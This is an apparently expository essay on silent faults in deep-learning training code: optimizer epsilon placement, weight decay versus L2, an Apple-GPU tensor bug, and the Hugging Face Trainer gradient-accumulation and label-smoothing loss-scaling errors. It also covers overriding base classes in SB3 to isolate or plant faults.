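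Gradient clipping can hide the fault even from someone who uses SGD. If the correct gradient has a length of 2, the faulty one has a length of 16, and SB3 would cut both to 0.5, so the optimizer receives the same gradient either way. If the correct length is 0.2, the faulty one is 1.6 and clipping reduces it to 0.5, so SGD receives a gradient 2.5 times too long. Adam corrects for most of this error but not all of it, because clipping now rescales each minibatch by a different amount. Minibatches with small gradients therefore influence Adam's averages more than they would in the correct program.

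Adam masks a scaling bug less completely when the bug affects only part of the loss, such as PPO's value loss. For vector observations, SB3 uses separate policy and value networks, so a wrong weight on the value loss mainly rescales the value network's gradients, and Adam cancels most of the change. For images, the two networks share their convolutional layers by default. The wrong weight then changes the balance between the policy and value gradients in those layers, and Adam cannot undo the resulting change in the direction of the combined gradient.

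A masked fault that had no effect in one run will change the results of the same code once somebody switches to SGD, raises epsilon or adds a penalty whose gradient the fault does not scale.

### Where epsilon goes

Libraries disagree about where epsilon belongs in RMSprop. PyTorch adds it after taking the square root, so the denominator is √v + ε. TensorFlow adds it first, which gives √(v + ε), and PyTorch's RMSprop documentation includes a note about the difference. With a steady gradient of 0.00001 and an epsilon of 0.00001, the two versions give

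after the root: 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.00001) = 0.5

inside the root: 0.00001 / √(0.0000000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.0032

so PyTorch's version moves the weight about 158 times as far. The table gives step factors for other gradients. The first two columns apply to Adam as well as to PyTorch's RMSprop, because the two have the same step factor when the gradient is steady.

| Steady gradient | ε = 0.00000001, after the root | ε = 0.00001, after the root | ε = 0.00001, inside the root |
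|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.032 |
| 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0032 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.00032 |

The last row shows how much epsilon can matter in Adam. A weight with a gradient of 0.000001 moves at nearly the full learning rate with PyTorch's default epsilon, and at an eleventh of it with the value that SB3 sets for PPO. SB3 drops this value when the user passes other optimizer settings, so a user can switch to PyTorch's default by accident.

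Epsilon inside the square root behaves like a much larger epsilon outside it, because the smallest possible denominator is √ε instead of ε, so default values are hard to compare. The default is 1e-7 in Keras 2 (*RMSprop* page) and in keras3, the R interface to Keras 3 (*optimizer_rmsprop* documentation). It was 1e-10 in TensorFlow 1, according to MindSpore's *Function Differences with tf.compat.v1.train.RMSPropOptimizer*.

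| RMSprop version | Default epsilon | Position | Smallest denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 0.00000001 | after the root | 0.00000001 |
| Keras 2 and 3 | 0.0000001 | inside | 0.00032 |
| TensorFlow 1 | 0.0000000001 | inside | 0.00001 |
| SB3's A2C, default | 0.00001 | after the root | 0.00001 |
| SB3's A2C, TensorFlow-like option | 0.00001 (recommended) | inside | 0.0032 |

The last two rows have the same epsilon, but their smallest denominators differ by a factor of 316. Copying epsilon from a TensorFlow paper into PyTorch can introduce this difference unnoticed.

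SB3's developers ran into this problem themselves in 2020, when they were trying to make their PyTorch library match its TensorFlow predecessor, Stable Baselines. One developer reported that SB3 was still consistently worse on a few of the Atari games he had tested. He had already found that the last convolutional layer had 32 filters instead of 64, a mistake that a colleague traced to code copied from another project, but correcting it did not close the gap. The changes they merged, in Stable-Baselines3's *Match performance with stable-baselines (discrete case)* (2020), included an optimizer named `RMSpropTFLike`, which moves epsilon inside the square root and starts the running average v at one instead of zero.

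The starting value of v changes the size of early steps. PyTorch's RMSprop starts with v = 0 and, unlike Adam, does not correct for it. With α = 0.99, the first update leaves v at one hundredth of g², so √v is a tenth of the gradient and the step is about ten times the learning rate. The TensorFlow-like version starts with v = 1, so if the gradient stays at 0.01, its first step is about a hundredth of the learning rate. After 100 updates, the step is about 1.25 times the learning rate in PyTorch's version and 0.017 times in the TensorFlow-like one, which needs some 900 updates to reach 0.7. The TensorFlow-like version therefore warms up slowly, while PyTorch's takes its longest steps at the start, when the agent has seen the least data. This is a plausible reason for the difference in stability, though SB3's developers changed the starting value and another detail together and did not separate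 their effects.

Stable-Baselines3 (SB3) includes the TensorFlow-like optimizer as an option, but A2C still uses PyTorch's RMSprop by default. SB3's *Migrating from Stable-Baselines* warns that this gives "different and potentially more unstable results", and SB3 prints no warning at run time. The 2020 version of the optimizer's code could also mislead readers, because its description lists moving epsilon inside the square root as a change but keeps PyTorch's statement that the implementation takes the square root before adding epsilon.

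Changing epsilon's value can alter an agent even when its position in the formula stays fixed. When Stable-Baselines3's maintainers announced version 1.0, they showed learning curves for two A2C agents that differed only in epsilon, 1e-5 for one and 1e-7 for the other, and called the difference big. In *Do stable-baselines implementations include improvements that are discovered after the paper is released?*, batu (2020) asked whether the library would adopt later improvements as defaults. A maintainer answered that neither value was better everywhere. Agents with the smaller epsilon learned faster but less stably, and he recalled CartPole runs that never quite reached the maximum return of 500. Agents with the larger epsilon took longer but ended with stable results. This is one developer's recollection, but it fits the formula, since a smaller epsilon lets weights with tiny, noisy gradients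 move at nearly full speed.

### L2 regularisation and weight decay

Two ways of pulling weights towards zero have long shared a name. L2 regularisation adds a penalty of (λ/2)·θ² to the loss, which adds λ·θ to the gradient. Weight decay shrinks the weight directly. With plain SGD they are the same thing:

θ − γ·(g + λ·θ) = (1 − γ·λ)·θ − γ·g

L2 regularization and weight decay differ with Adam because the L2 penalty's gradient enters m and v, and Adam then divides it by √v̂ with the rest of the gradient. The table shows approximately how much a weight of 1 shrinks per update with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01. This is for the case where the gradients from the loss fluctuate around zero, so only the penalty has a steady direction.

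| Typical size of the loss gradient | Adam with L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Adam with an L2 penalty therefore shrinks weights with large gradients least. In the last row, the weight receives no gradient from the loss, like one that feeds a dead ReLU unit. The penalty is then the whole gradient, and Adam's scale invariance makes the step equal to the full learning rate. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would leave that first step almost unchanged, even though λ is supposed to control the strength of the pull. AdamW shrinks all four weights by the same amount.

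Loshchilov and Hutter explained the difference between an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW. They noted that common implementations of Adam applied an L2 penalty but called it weight decay. For a time, PyTorch's documentation attributed the L2 penalty in its ordinary Adam to changes proposed in that paper. A user questioned this on PyTorch's forum, in *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*, because the source code contained a standard L2 penalty and a separate AdamW existed. PyTorch's developers corrected the text in *Update Adam documentation*, which acknowledges that Adam "is doing L2 regularization and not decoupled weight decay". They traced the misleading attribution to a single line of an algorithm in the paper.

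PyTorch still names Adam's argument `weight_decay` but now describes it as an L2 penalty. Setting `decoupled_weight_decay=True` turns Adam into AdamW, and PyTorch currently implements AdamW by calling Adam with that option on, so one wrong Boolean value is enough to swap the two optimizers.

Adam and AdamW also have different default values for `weight_decay`, 0 for Adam and 0.01 for AdamW, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* shows. A user who changes only the class name in a PPO script therefore also switches on weight decay. At PPO's learning rate of 0.0003, the decay multiplies every weight by 0.999997 at each update. With SB3's defaults, a run of a million environment steps contains about 156,000 updates, enough to shrink a weight that gets no gradient by 37%.

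The same weight-decay value λ can also cause stronger or weaker decay in different AdamW implementations. PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate, but MosaicML's training library Composer does not, according to its *DecoupledAdamW* page. Composer's default of 0.00001 gives the same decay as PyTorch's 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.001. Using 0.01 in Composer makes the decay a thousand times stronger, and a weight with no other gradient would then lose half its size in about 69 updates. The page warns users to choose much smaller values.

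### Adam's default averages in long runs

Leaving a default unchanged can also be a fault. By default, Adam's m, a running average of gradients, reflects roughly the last 10 updates, and its v, a running average of squared gradients, reflects roughly the last 1,000. PPO in SB3 makes 320 updates per batch of experience, so v still carries information from about three batches back, when the agent was behaving differently.

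Suppose a weight's gradient has been almost zero for thousands of updates, and then the agent reaches a new part of its environment and the gradient jumps to a constant value. The average m responds quickly to the jump, but v responds slowly. Adam's first step after the jump is 3.2 times the learning rate, and its twelfth is 6.6 times the learning rate. This happens even when the new gradient is small, as long as it is well above epsilon. If the gradient is 0.000001, steps still reach about six times the learning rate with an epsilon of 0.00000001, but stay below a tenth of the learning rate with an epsilon of 0.00001.

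*Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dohare, Lan and Mahmood, 2023) identified this behaviour as a cause of policy collapse, in which an agent learns well, keeps training and then becomes dramatically worse. The paper reported collapse on standard simulated-robot tasks with commonly used settings, and showed on a two-state task that Adam's defaults could produce it. Setting β₁ equal to β₂ largely prevented collapse, and strong L2 regularisation also helped in many cases. When β₁ and β₂ are equal, m̂ and v̂ weight past gradients identically. An average can never exceed the root-mean-square of the same numbers with the same weights, so no step exceeds the learning rate. With the defaults, the longest possible step is about 7.3 times the learning rate.

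The two-state task is evidence that Adam alone can cause a collapse. On simulated robots, other things also change during a long run, including the network's ability to keep learning, so it is harder to tell how much of a collapse is due to Adam. A short test run looks healthy because the default settings cause harm late in training.

### The Apple-GPU bug that froze an encoder

In all the faults so far, the library still computes its documented formula. *The bug that taught me more about PyTorch than years of using it* (Elana Simon, October 2025) describes a case where it did not. Simon was training a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose encoder turns an input into many features, only a few of them active at once, and whose decoder rebuilds the input from those features. The loss stopped falling much too early, and changing the learning rate, schedule and layer sizes did not help.

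When she looked at the weights directly, the decoder's were changing and the encoder's were identical to their starting values down to the last decimal place. The encoder's gradients were present and large, with a maximum of 2.35 million. SGD updated the encoder normally and Adam did not. Adam's stored averages gave a stranger clue:

| Largest stored value | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| m, the gradient average | 196,000 | 1,700,000 |
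| v, the squared-gradient average | 0 | 118,000,000,000 |

If v is zero, Adam divides by epsilon alone. With a learning rate of 0.001, the step would be 0.001 × 196,000 / 0.00000001, or about 20 billion. The weights should have changed enormously, but they had not moved.

Simon suspected a precision problem and switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, and training then worked. But PyTorch does not support 64-bit numbers on Apple GPUs, so she had also moved the program to the CPU. Training worked just as well there with 32-bit numbers, which ruled out precision as the cause and pointed to the Apple GPU code.

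The encoder's weights were laid out differently in memory from the decoder's. A matrix is contiguous if reading it row by row means reading memory in order. When PyTorch transposes a matrix (swaps its rows and columns), it leaves the numbers in place and changes only the order in which it reads them. Simon's code had initialized the encoder by cloning the transposed decoder, and PyTorch's `clone` keeps the original's layout. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adam* shows that Adam gives m and v the same layout as the weights they track, so the encoder's weights, m and v were all non-contiguous.

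From there, each of Adam's operations either worked or failed on its own:

1. `lerp_` updated m correctly.
2. `mul_` multiplied v by β₂ correctly, but v was still zero.
3. `addcmul_` should have added the squared gradient to v. It computed the result, wrote it to a temporary contiguous copy and discarded the copy, so v stayed at zero.
4. `addcdiv_` should have changed the weight. It failed the same way, and the weight stayed where it was.

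PyTorch's Apple-GPU code makes the temporary copy automatically, because Apple's software could not originally work with scattered memory. This is harmless for an input, but for an output the operation must copy the result back. `mul_` included that step, while the two faulty operations did not. If only `addcmul_` had failed, the weights would have exploded and exposed the bug at once, but the failure of `addcdiv_` hid it.

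SB3's `RMSpropTFLike` calls the same two operations, so it would also have frozen the encoder. AdamW applies its weight decay with `mul_`, which worked, so it would presumably have shrunk the encoder's weights slowly towards zero without applying gradient updates.

Simon was using PyTorch 2.2.1. An Apple engineer had already repaired the two operations in version 2.4, in nearly the same way as Simon's fix. From macOS 15, Apple's software handles non-contiguous arrays directly. On older systems, making each weight contiguous when creating it avoids the problem.

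PyTorch's *Fix fill_ where input tensor has a storage offset* had earlier corrected a related fault that gave wrong results when a program filled part of an array in place. While testing her fix, Simon found the original fault again in current PyTorch, in the operations that fill an array with random numbers, including `normal_`, `uniform_` and `bernoulli_`. These operations leave a non-contiguous array unchanged. PyTorch's *Fix random_mps_impl to accept non-contiguous tensors* had already proposed a repair, but the fault was still there when Simon tested for it. She submitted another repair and reports that, as of PyTorch 2.10, these operations still fail on systems older than macOS 15. If a reinforcement-learning program used them to generate exploration noise in a non-contiguous array of zeros, the noise would stay at zero and the agent would never explore.

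## How overriding a base class introduces faults

When a user overrides a method, the library runs the user's code in place of its own. The method's signature specifies its name, its arguments and what it returns, but not the other work the original method did, such as dividing a loss by the right number or updating a stored average. An override that leaves this work out usually runs without an error.

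### Work that an override has to take over

Suppose a user wants one more layer in SB3's actor-critic policy, the class that PPO and A2C share, and adds it in the constructor:

```python
class MyPolicy(ActorCriticPolicy):
    def __init__(self, *args, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(*args, **kwargs)
        self.extra = th.nn.Linear(64, 64)
```

The call to `super().__init__` runs the original constructor, which builds the network and then passes the network's weights to the optimizer. `extra` does not exist yet, so the optimizer never updates it. If the policy uses `extra`, the layer keeps its random starting values for the whole run, and the other layers adapt to them. PyTorch still computes gradients for `extra`, but SB3 clears gradients through the optimizer, so these accumulate and count toward the 0.5 limit that SB3 places on the combined length of all the policy's gradients. SB3's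 documented method for adding layers, `_build_mlp_extractor`, avoids the problem because SB3 calls it before creating the optimizer.

A user can just as easily lose a default, such as SB3's larger epsilon for Adam. The policy code sets it only if the user passed no optimizer arguments and the optimizer class is exactly Adam, so passing `weight_decay=0.0001`, or even an empty dictionary, brings back PyTorch's smaller value. So does using any subclass of Adam, even one that only adds a print statement. An experimenter who compares PPO with and without weight decay is then also comparing two values of epsilon, which matters mostly for weights with tiny gradients. A2C, by contrast, can override the user's choices. If the user passes optimizer arguments without naming an optimizer class, A2C by default replaces them with its own RMSprop settings.

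Keras lets users override `train_step`, the method that processes one batch inside `fit()`. According to its guide *Customizing what happens in fit() with TensorFlow*, the override has to run the network, compute the loss and gradients, and update the weights and metrics. It must also unpack any sample weights and pass them on for `fit()` to keep supporting them. The table shows four parts of the built-in step that are easy to leave out.

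| Part of the built-in step | Effect of leaving it out | Does Keras raise an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network with `training=True` | Dropout stays off, and batch normalisation never updates its stored averages | No |
| Adding the layers' own penalties, such as L2, to the loss | The model trains without regularisation | No |
| Passing on sample weights | Every example counts equally | Only if the code unpacks the batch into exactly two items |
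| Scaling up the loss in 16-bit mixed precision | Gradients start out 32,768 times too small | No |

The last fault arises because Keras's optimizer divides the gradients by the loss scale even if the override did not multiply the loss by it. With Adam, omitting the multiplication is equivalent to raising epsilon from 0.0000001 to about 0.0033.

The `training` argument is easy to forget because Keras supplies a value when the user does not. Skerry-Ryan, Salazar and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Layers*, explain that Keras first searches the surrounding calls for a value and otherwise assumes False. Their own library for sequence models makes `training` a required argument, so omitting it raises an error. They concede that this is ugly, but argue that a researcher could lose weeks to a silent mistake of this kind.

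### The fragile base class problem

An override that was correct when written can also become wrong later without being edited. Software engineers call this the fragile base class problem. *A Study of the Fragile Base Class Problem* (Mikhajlov and Sekerinski, 1998) illustrates it with a class called Bag, which stores items. Bag has a method `add` for one item and a method `addAll` for many, and `addAll` works by calling `add` repeatedly. A user writes a subclass that counts items by overriding `add` to increase a counter. Later, Bag's developers rewrite `addAll` to insert all the items directly. Bag still stores the same items, but if a program adds five items with `addAll`, the subclass's counter stays at zero. Neither piece of code is wrong by itself, but the subclass relied on `addAll` calling `add`, which Bag's developers never promised to preserve.

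Mikhajlov and Sekerinski then worked out rules that make such revisions provably safe. One is that a subclass should not rely on one base method calling another. Users of deep-learning libraries are often expected to break this rule, because the libraries' training classes consist largely of methods that call one another and that users are meant to replace.

A new method in the base class can also have the same name as one already in a subclass, as in a bug report in a forum thread started by laurb (2024). TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with rewards and preferences, has a DPOTrainer class that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It inherits from Trainer, the general training class in Hugging Face's Transformers library. DPOTrainer's `get_batch_samples` method generated sample answers from a model. Transformers 4.46.0 added a method with the same name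 to Trainer, for a different purpose, and called it in the training loop. Python ran DPOTrainer's version, which received a data iterator where it expected a model, and the program crashed. If the two methods had accepted the same types, the fault could have been silent.

How often the problem causes bugs in practice is less clear. Sabané, Guéhéneuc and colleagues (2017), in *Fragile base-class problem, problem?*, looked for risky inheritance patterns in seven open-source systems and found more than 112,000, but the classes involved were no more prone to faults than other classes. They also asked 41 people to examine 104 bugs from three of the systems, and none of the bugs came from a fragile base class. This is good evidence that the problem rarely causes reported bugs in ordinary software, but weaker evidence for machine learning, where a subclass that computes a slightly wrong loss would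 seldom lead to a bug report.

### Gradient accumulation in Hugging Face's Trainer

Trainer, which runs a model's training loop, is a well-documented example. Many people use it to adapt language models to new data. When a batch is too large for a graphics processor's memory, the user can switch on gradient accumulation, which should give the same update as the full batch.

Take two micro-batches. One contains 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and the other contains 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. A single batch of all 100 tokens would have a loss of

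(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.10

Until October 2024, each model returned the mean loss of its micro-batch, and Trainer divided it by the number of accumulation steps:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The reported loss was too high, and each token had the wrong weight in the gradients. In the correct calculation, every token has a weight of 1/100. In the faulty one, a token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, five times its proper weight, and a token in the long one has a weight of 1/180, a little over half its proper weight. In general, if G micro-batches contain N tokens in total, a token in a micro-batch of n tokens has N / (G × n) times its proper weight.

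If all the micro-batches are the same length, this factor is 1 and there is no fault. Models trained on text cut into equal blocks were therefore unaffected. The fault was worst for models trained on documents or conversations of very different lengths, with only one or two per micro-batch.

A user's GitHub issue, *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, explained the fault long before it was fixed. It describes two training texts of 11 and 101 tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the first token of each text is not a target, which leaves 10 and 100 targets. With one text per micro-batch, each token in the short text produced ten times the gradient of a token in the long one. A maintainer answered that automated tests already checked that accumulation gave the same results as a full batch, but such a test does not detect the fault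 if its micro-batches are equally long. The maintainers also said that every model class computed its own loss, so a change would break existing code throughout the library. Another user reported much worse results with accumulation than with a large batch, and the issue eventually went stale.

The fault came up again in October 2024, when the developers of Unsloth passed on a report from the user bnjmn_marie. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that each model's built-in loss was a default for simple cases, but Trainer had come to depend on it. A model receives only one micro-batch at a time, so it cannot count the tokens in the others. The Transformers team therefore changed Trainer to count the tokens in all the micro-batches first and pass the total to the model in a new `num_items_in_batch` argument. The model now adds up its token losses and divides by that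 total. The team had a fix for the most popular models within a day and asked contributors to help extend it to the rest.

One commenter in the NHacker Next discussion *Bugs in LLM Training* disputed that the old behaviour was a bug, arguing that it gave every example equal weight, while the new version gives every token equal weight. Another replied that this was not really a free choice, because training is meant to maximise the probability of the data. The first commenter's description is accurate only when each micro-batch contains a single example. With eight examples to a micro-batch, the old code gave equal weight to each token within a micro-batch and to each micro-batch within an update. The training objective therefore depended on how many examples fitted into memory, which is hard to defend as a design choice.

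### What an override of `compute_loss` must now do

Users who want a different loss often override Trainer's `compute_loss` method. Before the October 2024 fix, an override could return the mean loss of the micro-batch and leave the rest to Trainer. Since then, Trainer has passed `num_items_in_batch` to `compute_loss`, so an old override that doesn't accept the argument fails with an error. The quickest repair is to add the argument to the signature and ignore it. The program then runs, but the loss may be wrong.

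Whether it is wrong depends on a flag called `model_accepts_loss_kwargs`. If the flag is true, Trainer assumes that the loss already accounts for all the micro-batches and does not divide it by the number of accumulation steps. If the flag is false, it does. For the two micro-batches above, the combinations give these results:

| What the override returns | Flag | Loss behind the weight update |
|---|---|---|
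| Sum of token losses, divided by `num_items_in_batch` | true | (20 + 90) / 100 = 1.10 |
| Mean over the micro-batch | false | (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Mean over the micro-batch | true | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |

According to the method's documentation, users should set the flag to False if their loss ignores `num_items_in_batch`, because the loss might otherwise be "slightly" inaccurate. Kaira, a library with its own version of Trainer, reproduces this documentation. "Slightly" understates the problem, because the last row is too large by roughly the number of accumulation steps. Setting the flag to False avoids this but brings back the fault that the October fix removed. For a loss that averages over tokens, only the first row is right.

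Hugging Face's *Subclassing Trainer methods* presents a shortened version of DPOTrainer's `compute_loss` that accepts `num_items_in_batch` but never uses it. This is reasonable for DPO, whose loss is an average over pairs of answers, so the number of tokens is the wrong divisor. But it is safe only because TRL sets the flag to False in DPOTrainer's constructor, which the example leaves out. Someone who copies the method into a new subclass without setting the flag gets the result in the last row of the table.

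Users were unsure what the new argument meant. laurb wanted a custom loss that favoured precision and could find no explanation of how to use the argument. jiosephlee guessed in *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation* that `num_items_in_batch` was the batch size times the number of accumulation steps, which is the number of examples. If each micro-batch in the worked example contains one text, that number would be 2 instead of 100, and the loss would be 50 times too large. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* now defines the argument as the number of prediction targets across all the micro-batches.

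Trainer can also set the flag incorrectly. *Model_accepts_loss_kwargs detection based on **kwargs is too permissive* reports that Trainer turns the flag on for any model whose `forward` method accepts arbitrary extra arguments, unless the model declares otherwise. Many models accept extra arguments for unrelated reasons and ignore `num_items_in_batch`. Because their loss is a plain mean and Trainer skips the division, the result is again too large. A reply in the thread suggests running the model twice on the same input and changing only `num_items_in_batch`. If the model uses the number, doubling it should halve the loss.

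The fix had a smaller fault that lasted until 2026. For models that predict the next token, Trainer counted the first token of every text as a target, although there is no earlier token to predict it from. Two texts of 11 and 101 tokens gave 112 targets instead of 110, which made the loss 1.8% too small. With texts of 16 tokens, the loss was 6.25% too small. Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the count. Most people would never have noticed the fault, especially with Adam, whose updates depend little on the overall scale of the loss.

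Other libraries had written their own repairs in the meantime, and these could clash with later versions of Trainer. Swift, a library for fine-tuning language models, has a `compute_loss` override that includes a correction for a specific Transformers issue. Unsloth replaced parts of Trainer with its own code. According to a pull request on GitHub, Transformers 4.57 then scaled the loss twice for some models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, because these models were marked as not accepting the new argument, so Unsloth had to change its replacement code. Anyone who corrects a base class from outside has to notice when its developers make their own correction, and then remove one of the two.

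### Label smoothing and the fix that missed it

The October 2024 fix did not cover the loss that Trainer uses for label smoothing. Label smoothing is a common training option that discourages overconfidence by moving a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. When a user turns it on, Trainer ignores the model's loss and computes a smoothed one in a separate class, `LabelSmoother`.

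Issue 46731 on GitHub, from June 2026, reports that this class never received `num_items_in_batch`. `LabelSmoother` returned the mean over one micro-batch. Trainer, however, saw a model that accepted the new argument and skipped the division by the number of accumulation steps. The reporter trained a tiny language model on the same data in two ways and compared the norms, or overall lengths, of the gradients at the first three updates:

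| Update | One batch of 8 | Eight micro-batches of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3281 | 2.9545 | 9.01 |
| 2 | 0.3209 | 3.0083 | 9.37 |
| 3 | 0.3021 | 2.6038 | 8.62 |

If all the texts had been equally long, the ratio would have been exactly 8. It differed from 8 because of the old weighting fault, which again gave tokens in short texts too much weight. Without label smoothing, the ratio was about 1. When the reporter passed the argument to `LabelSmoother` and divided by it, the norms in the two runs agreed to four decimal places.

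The experiment ran without gradient clipping, which made the fault easier to see. Trainer's default limit of 1.0 would cut the faulty gradient from 2.95 to 1.0 and leave the correct one at 0.33, shrinking the difference from ninefold to threefold. Trainer's default optimizer, AdamW, would hide most of the remaining difference. The logged loss is also about eight times too high, which is probably the easiest sign to spot. One user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported an inflated loss with gradient accumulation in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*.

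The reporter of issue 46731 proposed a fix and a test that fails without it, but the issue does not show whether the fix was adopted. Until a release includes the fix, people who combine label smoothing with gradient accumulation should compare gradient norms themselves or switch off one of the two.

Label smoothing had left out part of the model's loss calculation once before. A next-token model's own loss shifts the labels by one position to compare each output with the following token. `LabelSmoother` instead compared each output with the token the model had just read, until Transformers' *Shifting labels for causal LM when using label smoother* added the shift. A model can learn to repeat its input almost perfectly, so the loss would have fallen quickly while the model learned nothing useful about predicting text.

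A similar gap appeared in reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO is an algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. TRL's GRPO trainer can compute its loss in ordinary PyTorch or with Liger, a set of faster routines from LinkedIn. kashif's *Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path* (May 2026) reported that the two routes scaled three versions of the loss differently. The PyTorch route divided the loss by the average number of tokens per process, but the Liger route never received the total token count needed to do the same. Turning on Liger could therefore change the size of the updates. The proposed fix was still a draft because it needed an unreleased version of Liger.

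### A reward with the wrong sign

A method's signature also can't specify whether training should increase or decrease a value. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, while PyTorch's optimizers minimise a loss, so every custom training method needs a minus sign somewhere. A value with the wrong sign still has the correct type and shape.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug that OpenAI introduced while reorganising its code. The team was training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone, using a reward learned from human ratings. They also used a KL penalty, which grew as the model's writing drifted from the original model's, to keep the text fluent. The bug flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

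An example with invented numbers shows why the combination mattered. The intended score is r − p, where r is the reward and p is the penalty.

| Text | r | p | Intended: r − p | Whole score reversed: −r + p | In effect, with the bug: −r − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive and fluent | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 10 | −12 | 12 | −8 |

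With this bug, the model scored best by writing fluent text that people disliked. If the whole score had been reversed, the model would have drifted into gibberish, and anyone looking at its output would have noticed. The human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The raters correctly gave this text low ratings, and each one pushed the model further in the wrong direction. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested that raters should be able to stop a training run, as workers on Toyota's production lines can stop the line.

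This mistake came from refactoring, not an override, but a subclass that returns a reward where the base class expects a loss would fail in the same way. It is also one of the few silent faults with a documented, extreme effect on behaviour. Most of the others in this section change how strongly a model learns from each example, which would be much harder to see in its output.

### When to inherit and when not to

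The main argument for inheritance is that the user writes very little. TRL's GRPO trainer generates answers for several training steps at once, because generating them one token at a time is slow. To do this, it overrides one method, `get_train_dataloader`, and changes essentially one line. With a batch size of 4 and eight steps per generation, it loads 32 prompts instead of 4. A reviewer can check a change like that in a minute. Inheritance also passes on fixes. People who used Trainer with its default loss got the October 2024 fix by upgrading, whereas anyone who had copied the training loop into their own project kept the fault until they changed the copy. Bad changes reach users in the same way. Hugging Face warns that Trainer's private methods, whose names begin with an underscore, may change without notice.

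Callbacks leave the training loop's code unchanged. Hugging Face recommends them for deciding when something should happen, such as saving or stopping early, and recommends subclassing for changing what Trainer computes. In the fastai library, callbacks can read and change anything in the loop, including the data, the loss and the gradients. Howard and Gugger (2020) explain in *fastai* that they adopted this design after repeated edits to support new techniques had made the loop unwieldy. They reported that they no longer had to edit the loop and had not yet found callbacks that interfered with one another.

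But callbacks with so much power can conflict. Suppose the loss is 2.0, one callback adds a penalty of 0.5 and another divides by 8 for gradient accumulation. Adding the penalty first gives 0.3125, but dividing first gives 0.75 and makes the penalty eight times too strong. Callbacks also depend on the names of the events in the loop. Howard and Gugger's paper calls the event before each batch `begin_batch`, while current versions of fastai call it `before_batch`. fastai ignores callback methods whose names don't match an event, so a `begin_batch` method copied from the paper would never run and would raise no error.

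When only the loss needs to change, passing in a function is probably the safest choice. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes the argument `compute_loss_func`, which takes a function of the model's outputs, the labels and `num_items_in_batch`. The function has no access to Trainer's other methods, so it cannot conflict with them or depend on the order in which they call one another. However, Trainer stops scaling the loss whenever the user supplies such a function, regardless of the model's flag. The function therefore has to do the scaling itself, and if it returns an ordinary mean, the loss is too large by roughly the number of accumulation steps. The function also cannot change how the model runs, so methods such as DPO, which needs a second model, still require a subclass.

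The remaining option is to copy the code and edit the copy. Transformers does this for its models, giving each a largely self-contained file so that a reader can follow the model without searching through base classes. This protects each file from changes to a shared class, but it also means that a fix must be made in every copy. A commenter in the NHacker Next discussion pointed out that this is why the October 2024 fix had to be applied to one model after another.

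Copied code also brings its own mistakes. In Skerry-Ryan and colleagues' library, every layer has a small configuration class with a method called `make`, which creates the layer. Researchers at Google often start a new layer by copying an old one, and a common error is to forget to change `make`:

```python
class NewLayer:
    class Config:
        def make(self):
            return OldLayer(self)   # should be NewLayer
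```

The researcher then trains a model with the old layer and attributes the results to the new one. If both layers need the same settings, the code raises no error. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues call this user error but say it has happened often enough to be a real drawback of their design. Their library includes a test that checks whether a layer handles padding and step-by-step processing correctly. A layer built through the faulty `make` would pass this test, because the old layer works correctly.

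## Overriding one method to plant or isolate a fault

Inheritance can also isolate a fault. Suppose a subclass replaces one small method of a well-tested library and inherits everything else. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause must be the new method or the way the rest of the code responds to it. Engineers use this to find faults in their own programs, and researchers use it to plant faults and measure their effects.

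### Changing one thing in SB3

Each of these classes plants one fault in PPO:

```python
class SigmoidPolicy(ActorCriticPolicy):      # wrong activation
    def _build_mlp_extractor(self):
        self.activation_fn = th.nn.Sigmoid
        super()._build_mlp_extractor()

class SGDPolicy(ActorCriticPolicy):          # wrong optimizer
    def _build(self, lr_schedule):
        super()._build(lr_schedule)
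        self.optimizer = th.optim.SGD(self.parameters(), lr=lr_schedule(1))

class ReversedPPO(PPO):                      # wrong training signal
    def train(self):
        self.rollout_buffer.advantages *= -1
        super().train()
```

All three call the original method through `super()`, so the user writes only the change. An activation function draws no random numbers, so with the same seed `SigmoidPolicy` starts from the same weights as ordinary PPO. `SGDPolicy` also starts from those weights, and on a CPU it collects the same first batch of experience, so its run differs from ordinary PPO only from the first weight update onward. Using `policy_kwargs` would change the activation or the optimizer with even less code.

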